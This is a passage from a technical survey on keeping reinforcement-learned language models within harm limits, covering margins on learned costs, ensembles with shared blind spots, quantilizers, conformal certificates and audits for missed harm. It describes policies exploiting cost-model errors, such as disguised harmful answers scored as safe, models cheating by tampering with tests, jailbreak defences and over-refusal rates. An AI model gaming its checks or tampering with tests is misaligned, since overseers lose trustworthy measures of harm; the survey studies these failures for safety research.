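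An error must also raise the policy's reward for optimisation to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that triggers that were rare at the start and went with worse answers became rarer during training, so the fault in the checker did no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. In another study they cite, researchers gave a judge eight biases. The policy began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

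Neither form of protection is permanent. A longer run gives the policy more chances to find a rare response, and a stricter limit increases the incentive to find responses with a low learned cost. New training data can also make an exploit easier to find. In one experiment from the survey, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

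## Tightening the limit by a margin

A developer who expects a policy to exploit errors in the learned cost can train it to meet a stricter limit than required. If at most 5% of responses may be harmful, training might limit the learned cost to 3%, leaving a margin of 2 percentage points. The margin can be the same for every response, or larger where the cost model is less certain. The table shows four common versions.

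| Hedge | What has to stay within the limit |
|---|---|
| Constant margin | The average learned cost plus a fixed amount |
| Confidence width | The average of each response's learned cost plus its own allowance for error |
| Several cost models | The average of the highest score that any of the models gives each response |
| All consistent cost functions | The average of the highest cost that any function consistent with the data gives each response |

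Developers can guess the size of a constant margin or calculate it from fresh labels, as in conformal methods. The padded constraint in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* is also a margin, but it covers only sampling error. A margin based on a confidence width is larger for responses that resemble few labelled examples. Developers with an ensemble of several models can use the worst score, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists two alternatives for rewards, the plain average and the average minus a multiple of the variance. For costs, the multiple is added.

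*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines the strictest version for a writing assistant whose cost is the amount of editing its users have to do. It keeps every cost function that agrees closely enough with the records, and assigns each response the highest cost any of these functions gives it. The paper calls this impractical to compute in general and uses it only in proofs. Chou and colleagues apply the same idea to demonstrations by trusting only what every consistent constraint allows.

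In simple cases, the worst consistent cost equals the estimate plus a confidence width. Suppose a drug's side effects are proportional to the dose, and the data are consistent with a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 per milligram. The worst consistent cost of a dose x is 0.6x, which is the estimate, 0.5x, plus a width of 0.1x. With a limit of 3, the highest permitted dose is 5 milligrams, instead of the 6 that the estimate alone would permit. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) uses the same equivalence for linear constraints with many variables.

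### The basic guarantee

Write c for the cost that the developer wants to limit, ĉ for the learned cost and w for the width. Suppose that c ≤ ĉ + w for every response the policy gives. Averaging over those responses gives

average c ≤ average (ĉ + w) ≤ limit.

The first inequality follows from the assumption, and the second is the padded constraint, so the policy satisfies the limit under c. The width only has to cover errors that understate harm on responses the policy gives.

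A constant margin needs less, because it only has to cover the average error under the trained policy. In the earlier example, with a measured cost of 2% and a true cost of 6.5%, the three errors added up to 4.5 points. With a 4.5-point margin, the measured cost would have to be at most 0.5% to meet the 5% limit. That margin would be enough only if the errors did not grow when the developer retrained the policy.

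Shmueli and Shperberg prove a margin theorem for their simulated agents and use the two-action example to show when it doesn't help. The cost model assigns a cost of 0 to an action whose true cost is 1, so the margin has to be at least 1, and a margin of 1 cannot certify any limit below 1. They conclude that the needed margin stays small only if the cost model assigns high costs to harmful actions in the situations the policy visits.

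### What the width assumes

Collecting more labels narrows a confidence interval but doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If 70% of annotators overlook a dangerous drug combination, the share who flag it settles at 0.3. The 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.3 ± 0.043 with 1,000 labels and 0.3 ± 0.014 with 10,000. Both intervals are right about the labelled cost, but the true cost is 1, and more labels only narrow the interval around 0.3.

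Even with independent noise, the usual interval is too narrow if earlier answers influence what the developer asks next. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) points out that the known intervals for this case are wider by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features that describe each option. With 100 features, they are ten times as wide.

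The worst case over all consistent cost functions also depends on which functions the developer considers. Suppose a linear cost model adds up one score for each drug that an answer recommends. Annotators have marked answers as safe (cost 0) if they recommend neither drug, only drug A or only drug B. The only linear function that fits these labels gives 0 to an answer that recommends both drugs, so the worst consistent cost is 0 even if the combination is deadly. If the model can also give the combination its own score, the labels don't constrain that score, and the worst case is the maximum cost. A richer class of functions is safer, but it forbids more answers of kinds that nobody has labelled.

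The width also has to be valid for the trained policy's responses, not just for those in the data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Its method runs a new policy only while a pessimistic estimate of the total cost stays within the limit, and otherwise switches to a prior policy for the rest of the run. The proof holds with probability 1 − δ, the assumed probability that the model's uncertainty range contains the truth.

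### Five models with one blind spot

Developers often measure a neural network's uncertainty by how much predictions vary across an ensemble. Suppose five cost models each estimate the probability that a response is harmful, and the uncertainty width is two standard deviations of their estimates.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Width | Padded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0 |
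| Rare slang insult | 0.10, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Dangerous instructions as story dialogue | 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 1 |

Few labels cover the insult, so the models' scores for it differ and the width is large. Their scores for the dialogue are similar because the models were all trained on labels from annotators who marked such answers safe. The error there is 0.97, but the width is only 0.013. A policy that gave only these dialogues would satisfy the padded constraint at a limit of 5%, even though all of its responses would be harmful. Using the highest of the five scores would not help, because it is 0.04, which is also below the limit.

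*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves, for models that judge quality, that no analysis of the scores can detect an error that all the models share. Applied to cost, the argument treats each score as the sum of the true cost, the shared error and the model's own error. If the true cost of a response were 0.5 higher and the shared error 0.5 lower, every score would be the same, and so would the disagreement between the models. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

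If each of J models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then

variance of the ensemble's average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five models and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.45 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.82 if ρ = 0.6. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.77. The expected disagreement, σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, falls from 0.80 to 0.32 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.6, so the models agree more even though their average is less reliable. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

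Ensembles help against errors that their members don't share. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems, averaging five judges' scores instead of using one judge raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not measurably improve on the plain average, but small differences were hard to detect because the model that wrote the attempts was right only 3% of the time.

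*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with reward models at Google. The models chose among sampled summaries, and a bigger reward model compared their choices with ordinary summaries. Summaries chosen by single models won 85.3% of these comparisons. Those chosen by ensembles of five won 87.3% if the members came from the same pretrained network and 90% if the researchers had pretrained each member separately. Models that come from the same pretrained network have more of its errors in common.

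Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five members shared. About 8% of the responses in the chatbot preference data were lists, and annotators preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the training examples, but that far from those examples all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with an ensemble of language models that judged maths solutions. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

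Because comparisons don't fix a zero point, two models trained on the same comparisons can shift all their scores for a prompt by different amounts. Taking the highest or lowest score across the models is then meaningless. To put the models on a common scale, Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. That term still doesn't tie zero to any level of harm.

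### Pessimistic costs in bandits and reinforcement learning

Pessimistic estimates come with strong guarantees when a system can measure the cost itself. Usmanova and colleagues start from a point known to be safe, measure the constraint at nearby points, and use the resulting pessimistic estimate to choose each step. With enough measurements, every step stays within the true constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. The measured points can lie slightly outside the safe region, so if that is unacceptable, they tighten the constraint by a constant that covers the distance. The proof assumes a linear constraint and numerical measurements with independent noise that averages to zero.

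*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends pessimism to sequences of decisions. For each situation and action, its algorithm, DOPE+, adds two allowances to the average observed cost. One covers noise in the observed costs and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The other covers uncertainty about what happens next, because the total can be underestimated even with a cautious cost estimate for every action, if the algorithm wrongly predicts which situations will follow. With high probability, the policy's expected cost is within the limit in every episode, rather than only on average across episodes.

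DOPE+ must be given a safe policy to start from, because it has no data for its first episodes. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between this policy's cost and the limit. If the limit is 10, starting from a policy with a cost of 9 gives a bound five times as large as starting from one with a cost of 5. *Safety by Design* (2026) doesn't need a known safe action in contextual bandits, where there is one decision per round. It also limits the actual cost in each round instead of the expected cost.

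Lindner and colleagues study the setting closest to human judgement, in which the constraint represents preferences such as comfortable driving. Their algorithm may try options that violate the constraint in a simulator, and only its final recommendation has to satisfy it. Here too, each query returns a number with zero-mean noise. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to d divided by the square of the distance between the constraint's boundary and the nearest option, so halving that distance quadruples the number of queries.

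Safe and unsafe labels can meet this assumption if the target is the labelled cost. If unsafe counts as 1 and safe as 0, a randomly chosen annotator's label is an unbiased measurement of the share of annotators who would object. Comparisons don't provide such a measurement. None of these theorems covers harm that annotators consistently overlook.

### The price of caution

The two-answer example from the first section shows how a margin reduces reward. Answer A has reward 3 and cost 2, answer B has reward 1 and cost −1, and the limit is 0.

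| Margin | Share of answer A | Average reward | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | Infinite |

With a margin above 1, no policy can satisfy the constraint under the learned cost. The multiplier then never stops rising, and training gives up any amount of usefulness for a slightly lower learned cost.

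*OmniPiano* (2026) measured both effects with simulated robot hands that play the piano under a limit on motor power. CPO, a standard algorithm, earned lower reward and played less accurately under limits of 4.32 and 14.4 than under limits of 43.2 and 144. Loosening the limit did not consistently help CUP, another standard algorithm. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest limit after five million training steps.

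A constant margin can be a wasteful way to correct a biased cost model. With stricter limits, the robot version of Safe RLHF had a worse trade-off than PbCRL. Li and colleagues explain that shifting the limit doesn't correct the shape of the learned cost distribution.

In chatbots, much of the downside of a tighter limit is over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures this as the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that a model refuses, directly or indirectly. A typical example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse a larger share of harmful prompts often makes it refuse more of these harmless ones too.

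*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers tested the defences on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Defence | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| ReFuse | 15.6% |
| Self-Reminder | 20.6% |
| RPO | 28.3% |

With each of the three defences, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. A developer who checked only those questions would have missed nearly all of the false alarms. Like a margin, these defences reduce missed harm but cause more false alarms, although they do not work by tightening the limit on a learned constraint.

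Over-refusal is avoidable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between current models. A low refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore adds 15 clearly dangerous requests to its 141 prompts about biological research, and a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of these 15. Developers can also train against over-refusal directly, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does by rewarding a model on harmless prompts for being helpful and for not refusing.

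### When a stricter limit does more harm

Tightening the limit can also increase true harm, as raising λ did in the three-answer example. The cost model scored the disguised harmful answer at −2. Suppose its true cost is 2, the same as the blunt answer's. The best policy at each limit is then as follows.

| Limit on learned cost | Disguised answers | Coverage coefficient | Average true cost | Harmful in total |
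|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8% | 2.9 | 0.59 | 53.1% |
| −0.60 | 23.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 | 44.0% |
| −1.50 | 52.2% | 27.7 | 0.59 | 53.1% |
| −1.89 | 89.2% | 79.5 | 1.68 | 89.2% |

A margin of 0.60 reduces harm, a margin of 1.50 undoes that reduction, and a margin of 1.89 makes the policy far more harmful than with no margin. The cost model is right about 99% of the reference policy's responses, but each tightening moves the policy towards the 1% it gets wrong. Between the first and last rows, the limit falls by 1.89 while the cost model's error grows from 0.59 to 3.57.

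A width that is large for unusual responses would prevent this. Adding 4 to the disguised answer's score would give it the same padded score as the blunt answer, and a stricter limit would then favour the cautious answer. A constant margin cannot do that, and neither can an ensemble whose members all make the same error.

### A hedge without a cost model

A developer can instead limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose no response becomes more than K times as likely as it was, and the cost is never negative. Then

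average cost = sum of (policy's probability × cost) ≤ K × sum of (reference probability × cost),

and the last sum is the reference policy's average cost. If the reference policy does harm in 0.1% of its responses and K is 10, the new policy does harm in at most 1%. This is true of any non-negative cost, including harm that no annotator would notice.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, maximizes expected usefulness under such a cap. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top share q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each of these actions becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, says that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected harm, and choosing from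 the top 1% at most 100 times. Picking the best of N samples obeys the same kind of cap with K = N, which gives the earlier bound of N × ε on safety hacking.

The cost has to be non-negative because otherwise harms and benefits could cancel out in the reference policy's average, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the reference policy has any guarantee.

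Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and it fell over when trained to maximise that reward. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was also much better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations.

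The cap also has to apply to the system's whole sequence of actions, because small factors multiply over a sequence. If a language model may raise the probability of each token, or word fragment, by 1%, it can make a 500-token response 145 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when they have to act repeatedly.

The greatest weakness is an unsafe reference policy, because K can be no larger than the limit divided by the reference policy's rate of harm. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, so with K = 2 the bound allows a policy whose responses are all harmful. After the third round of Safe RLHF, the rate was 2.45%. A limit of 5% would then permit a K of about 2, which is enough to choose from the better half of the responses. To use K = 100 under the same limit, a developer would need a reference policy that gives at most one harmful response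 in 2,000. A filter can lower the reference policy's rate of harm, but the cap still allows the new policy to produce the harmful responses that the filter misses up to K times as often.

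## Checking the policy that optimisation returns

A developer who guesses a margin doesn't know whether it is large enough. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered, calculates the margin from errors on held-out examples. The calculation works for a random new example but can fail for one that an optimiser has picked, so recent work checks the optimiser's output.

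### A margin from held-out errors

In split conformal prediction, the developer keeps some labelled examples out of the cost model's training data. Suppose experts have scored the harm of ten such responses from 0 to 1. Subtracting the learned cost from each expert score gives the cost model's errors, which are positive where it understates harm. In increasing order, they are

−0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40.

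A margin covers a response if the learned cost plus the margin is at least the expert score. To cover a share 1 − α of new responses, the developer sets the margin to the k-th smallest error on m held-out responses, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. For 80% coverage with ten held-out responses, 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the margin is the ninth smallest error, 0.15. The error on an eleventh response from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so the margin covers that response with probability 9/11, or 82%. For 90% coverage, the margin is the largest error, 0.40. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 held-out responses.

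This argument holds for any cost model and any distribution of errors, provided the new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them. This is true of a random response from the same policy, but not of one that an optimiser picked for its high reward and low learned cost. If the error of 0.40 occurs on a kind of response with an unusually high reward, the optimiser may return that kind every time.

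### C-MICL and its independence assumption

In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) try to extend the guarantee to the optimiser's choice. Their method, C-MICL, is for planning problems such as the design of a chemical reactor, where a learned model predicts a quantity that must stay within a permitted range. In the version for numerical predictions, a second model estimates the likely size of the first model's error at each point. Conformal prediction then scales these estimates to form intervals around the predictions, and the optimiser may choose only points whose whole interval is within the permitted range.

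The theorem guarantees that a point the optimiser may choose is truly feasible with a probability of at least 1 − α, say 90%. If such a point's interval contains the true value, that value must be within the permitted range, so it is enough to prove that the interval contains the true value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction can guarantee this among all truly feasible points and, separately, among all truly infeasible ones. To extend the guarantee to the points the optimiser may choose, Ovalle and colleagues assume that, within each group, whether a point passes the padded constraint is independent of whether its interval contains the true value.

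For infeasible points, this independence assumption presupposes what the theorem is supposed to prove. If an infeasible point passes, its interval lies inside the permitted range and its true value lies outside, so the interval cannot contain the true value. Passing and having an interval that contains the true value therefore never occur together, and such events are independent only if one of them has probability zero. Since the intervals contain the true value for at least 90% of infeasible points, the assumption can hold only if infeasible points never pass.

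Ovalle and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable but acknowledge that it could fail if the optimiser's options are concentrated where coverage is poor. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their tests, on a simulated reactor and on food baskets for humanitarian aid, at least 90% of the solutions to 100 problems were truly feasible.

### Exact coverage with any level of risk

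*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage at random points does not limit how often an optimiser's choice is infeasible. The paper's example uses points in a unit square, which could represent the doses u and v of two drugs, each between 0 and 1. The combination is safe if u + v is at most 1, but the learned constraint omits u and requires only that v is at most 1, so its error is u.

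If the held-out doses are spread evenly over the square, the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With many held-out examples, the margin for 80% coverage is close to 0.8, and the padded constraint requires v to be at most 0.2. The margin covers 80% of random doses, as intended.

Now suppose that every task's objective rewards using as much of the second drug as possible, so the optimiser always picks v = 0.2. In some tasks the objective also rewards using as little of the first drug as possible, and the optimiser returns doses of 0 and 0.2, which are safe. In the others it rewards using as much of the first drug as possible, and the optimiser returns 1 and 0.2, which are unsafe. The share of unsafe answers equals the share of tasks of the second kind, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. A margin for 99% coverage would lower v to 0.01, but a total of 1.01 is still unsafe. The same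 can happen with a learned constraint whose errors average zero.

Reweighting, which statisticians often use to correct for a mismatch between two sets of data, doesn't work here. It would count a held-out example double if the optimiser is twice as likely to pick it. But the optimiser's answers all lie on the line v = 0.2, where random doses have zero probability of falling, so no weights on the held-out doses can represent them. Thind and colleagues prove that reweighting fails in this way whenever the padded constraint binds, meaning that the optimiser's answer is exactly at the limit. Their proof assumes that the errors have a continuous distribution and that any further correction doesn't depend on the held-out data. The constraint only has to bind in some tasks for reweighting to fail. In one of their studies, it bound in 64% of answers on one problem and 70% on another.

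Reweighting can still work for a language model, which gives each response a probability instead of always returning the best one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reference policy that already meets the limit and caps how much more likely any response may become, much as a quantilizer does. To set the cap, the method raises it step by step and estimates the harm at each step by reweighting labelled responses from the reference policy. Each estimate includes an allowance for one unseen harmful response of the largest possible weight.

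Suppose the weights of 1,000 labelled responses total 1,000, the harmful responses account for 40, and the largest possible weight is 5. The estimate is (40 + 5)/(1,000 + 5) = 4.5%, below the 5% limit. If the next cap raises the harmful responses' weight to 55 and the largest possible weight to 10, the estimate becomes (55 + 10)/(1,000 + 10) = 6.4%, so the method keeps the earlier cap. The guarantee applies to the policy the method selects, though its harm rate may exceed the limit by an amount that is small if replacing one labelled response would barely change the cap. In a synthetic test modelled on biomolecular design, more than 80% of proposed sequences became infeasible without the cap, while the method controlled the infeasibility rate. The theorem assumes exact weights, which the researchers could only approximate.

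### Calibrating on the optimiser's answers

Thind and colleagues' method, Selected-Risk Calibration (SRC), tests the answers that the optimiser returns. The selected risk is the probability that the answer to a new task violates the true constraint. The developer draws tasks from the distribution expected in use and splits them into separate sets. The developer uses some sets to choose a margin, which may be constant or larger where the learned model is less certain. The developer then fixes the margin, solves a fresh set of tasks, and checks every answer with a simulator.

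The Clopper-Pearson bound is an upper bound on the selected risk, calculated from the number of violations. It is the highest risk at which the probability of seeing that many violations or fewer is at least ε. SRC certifies the margin if the bound is no higher than the target, and it returns nothing if no margin passes.

The main study tested 40 margins against a target of 12%, with 300 tasks per test. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 5%, it set ε to 0.05/40 = 0.125%, so a margin passed if it had at most 19 violations. A margin with a selected risk above 12% has less than a 0.125% chance of passing. Adding these chances over the 40 margins gives the theorem that, with probability at least 95%, every certified margin has a selected risk of at most 12%. A different solver needs a new certificate. As with HC-RLHF, the test data must be separate, and future tasks must come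 from the same distribution.

The experiments simulated a methane reactor, a chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. With no margin, between 37% and 51% of the optimiser's answers violated the true constraint. A conformal margin that covered about 90% of random points hardly changed the violation rate, which was then between 35% and 49%.

In a separate set of 30 runs, similar margins covered 90% to 99% of random points, but they covered less than 90% of the optimiser's answers in 26 of the runs, and as little as 17%. Random points equally close to the boundary had better coverage in almost every run where the comparison was possible, so the loss came mainly from the optimiser's selection of points. C-MICL's scaled margin didn't prevent this loss. With a neural network as the learned model, coverage of the answers was below 90% in all five runs.

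The certificates were valid when the researchers checked 22 certified margins on 200 new tasks each. The highest violation rate was 5%. Eight rejected margins had violation rates between 13% and 20%, so rejecting them was correct.

They also compared SRC's more flexible correction, which is fitted partly to errors at the optimiser's answers, with seven other methods. Every method could give up performance up to the same limit. SRC's correction had no more violations than the other method in 57 of 62 comparisons. The table shows some of the violation rates at the highest limit, which is the amount of performance C-MICL gives up at its published setting.

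| Method | Reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC's correction | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Ensemble of five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

With SRC's correction, violation rates were still 42%, 18% and 35% at the smallest budget, so the correction does not replace the certificate. C-MICL also did much worse in these tests than in its original ones, which included the same reactor. Thind and colleagues used different learned models, and some of their tasks deliberately steered the optimiser towards points where the learned model's predictions were too optimistic.

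All of these are engineering problems where a simulator can be trusted to show whether an answer is feasible. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs.

### When the check is a noisy human

Thind and colleagues point out that the certificate works for any fixed procedure whose output someone can check. For a chatbot, the developer would fix the trained policy, collect its responses to new prompts, and ask annotators to label them. The certificate then gives an upper bound on the share of responses that annotators flag.

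Suppose annotators flag none of 300 responses. If they would flag a fraction r of the policy's responses overall, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% at r = 0.99%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that r is at most about 1%. This calculation doesn't use the cost model, so only label error remains of the three errors that separate measured cost from true cost.

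If annotators miss a fraction m of harmful responses, the flagged rate is at least (1 − m) times the true rate, and therefore

true harm ≤ bound on the flagged rate/(1 − m).

| Share of harms that annotators miss | Bound on true harm after 0 flags in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 100% | None |

Even if annotators miss 20% or half of all harms, 300 responses without a flag are still strong evidence that harm is rare. The bound on true harm becomes uninformative as the miss rate approaches 100%, and collecting more labels helps little. Three thousand responses without a flag would bound the flagged rate at 0.1%, but if annotators miss 99% of harms, the true harm rate could still be 10%.

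Training tends to raise m because it removes the harms that annotators recognise and leaves those they overlook, or makes them more common, as in safety hacking. In the earlier example of blunt and subtle harm, m rose from 20% to 80%, which makes the bound 5%. A developer who used the old value of m would report 1.25%.

In the worst case, the policy has learned to recommend a drug combination that no annotator recognises as dangerous. Annotators would then flag none of the 300 responses, even if all were harmful.

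### Conformal margins from noisy labels

A conformal margin also depends on the held-out labels. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that calibrating on noisy labels guarantees coverage of the noisy labels but does not guarantee coverage of the true ones without further assumptions.

Random labelling mistakes usually make the margin larger than necessary, because a wrong label usually looks like a large error by the classifier. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on the labels of one annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. They aimed for 90% coverage and got about 93%, measured against the majority's labels.

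Coverage fell when the noise relabelled the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues compare this noise to medical data in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. Annotators who miss harm in a response make the same kind of error. In the ten-response example, suppose the error of 0.40 came from a dangerous answer with an expert score of 0.70 and a learned cost of 0.30. If annotators overlook the danger and score it 0.10, the recorded error is −0.20. The largest recorded error is then 0.15, so the margin for 90% coverage drops from 0.40 to 0.15.

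*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) describes one correction for noise of a known size. It assumes that a share δ of the held-out examples is bad and the rest are typical of clean data. To leave at most a share α of new examples uncovered, the developer aims to leave at most α(1 − δ) of the recorded examples uncovered. If δ is 20% and α is 10%, the target is 8%. Even if all the uncovered examples were clean, they would make up only 8/80 = 10% of the clean examples. But if annotators mislabel mainly subtle harm, the correctly labelled examples contain too little of it to be typical of clean data, as the correction assumes they are.

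A correction that works for any pattern of errors has to subtract the full share of wrong labels from the coverage measured on the noisy labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, the developer must aim for about 95% coverage to be sure of 90%. If 10% are wrong, the target rises to about 100%, which leaves no useful margin. Einbinder and colleagues also state this result, although their formula gives the adjustment the wrong sign.

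More precise methods use the error rates for each kind of label. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) reports one test, with artificial noise in 20% of the labels, in which such a correction lowered coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and made the prediction sets smaller. Overestimating the noise is risky because it makes the intervals too narrow, as *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found. The method for many classes assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, which is false if annotators miss subtle harm more often than obvious harm.

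### Relabelling in rounds

A developer can also label the trained policy's responses and retrain in rounds, as Safe RLHF did. This corrects errors that annotators can see. In the three-answer example, the cost model gave the disguised harmful answer a cost of −2. If annotators recognise the harm and the learned cost rises to 2, the share of harmful answers at a limit of 0 falls from 53% to 33%, and tightening the limit further now reduces it each time. If annotators mark the disguised answer safe, the new labels reinforce its low cost, and further rounds change nothing.

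Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated relabelling for rewards. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human annotators and trained a much smaller policy over four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences on responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most versions of the procedure the gains diminished after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

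Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the original policy was also reliable, whereas runs with other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The experiments treated the large reward model's judgements as the truth, so they show how relabelling reduces model error but do not cover label error.

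A developer who has no new labels can still use the old ones more selectively. At each step, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) fits a simple local model around the current solution and keeps the next step within the region covered by the data used to fit that model. This can make the model more accurate where the optimiser is working, but it does not independently check the result.

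Every round also produces a new policy, and the old certificate doesn't apply to it. In control engineering, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old threshold to account for the change in policy. Labels from earlier rounds are difficult to reuse because each policy depends on past data and determines what data comes next, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains. The simplest solution is to use separate labels for retraining and for the final test.

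A developer who may need several attempts should also make each test stricter. At 95% confidence, certifying a flagged rate of at most 1% requires 299 responses without a flag. To allow for ten attempts with the same overall confidence, each test requires 528 such responses.

### Auditing for missed harm

The bound on true harm depends on m for the trained policy. Measuring m requires an audit by a better judge than the original annotators, such as a pharmacist for medical advice, or annotators with more time and reference tools. The audit has to include responses that nobody flagged, because missed harm can only be found there.

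Suppose annotators flag 50 of 10,000 responses. Experts re-examine all 50 and find that 40 are harmful. They also check 500 random unflagged responses and find that five, or 1%, are harmful. That suggests annotators missed about 100 harmful responses among the 9,950 they didn't flag. The total would then be about 140, which means a true rate of about 1.4%, with annotators missing roughly 71% of harmful responses. Because the sample contained only five harmful responses, the estimate is uncertain. At 95% confidence, up to 2.1% of the unflagged responses could be harmful, which would put the true rate at about 2.5%.

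Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this kind of audit into a formal test. They use language models as the cheap judge and people as the trusted one, but the same calculation works for annotators and experts. A small expert-labelled set provides estimates of the false-alarm rate a and the missed-harm rate m. The formula from the discussion of label errors then converts the limit on true harm, L, into a flagged rate q. To pass, the policy's flagged rate has to be below

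q − 1.645 × √(q(1 − q)/N + L²m(1 − m)/H + (1 − L)²a(1 − a)/S),

where N is the number of cheap labels, and H and S are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the expert set. The first term under the root covers chance in the cheap labels, and the other two cover uncertainty about m and a. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a policy that is over the limit at about 5%.

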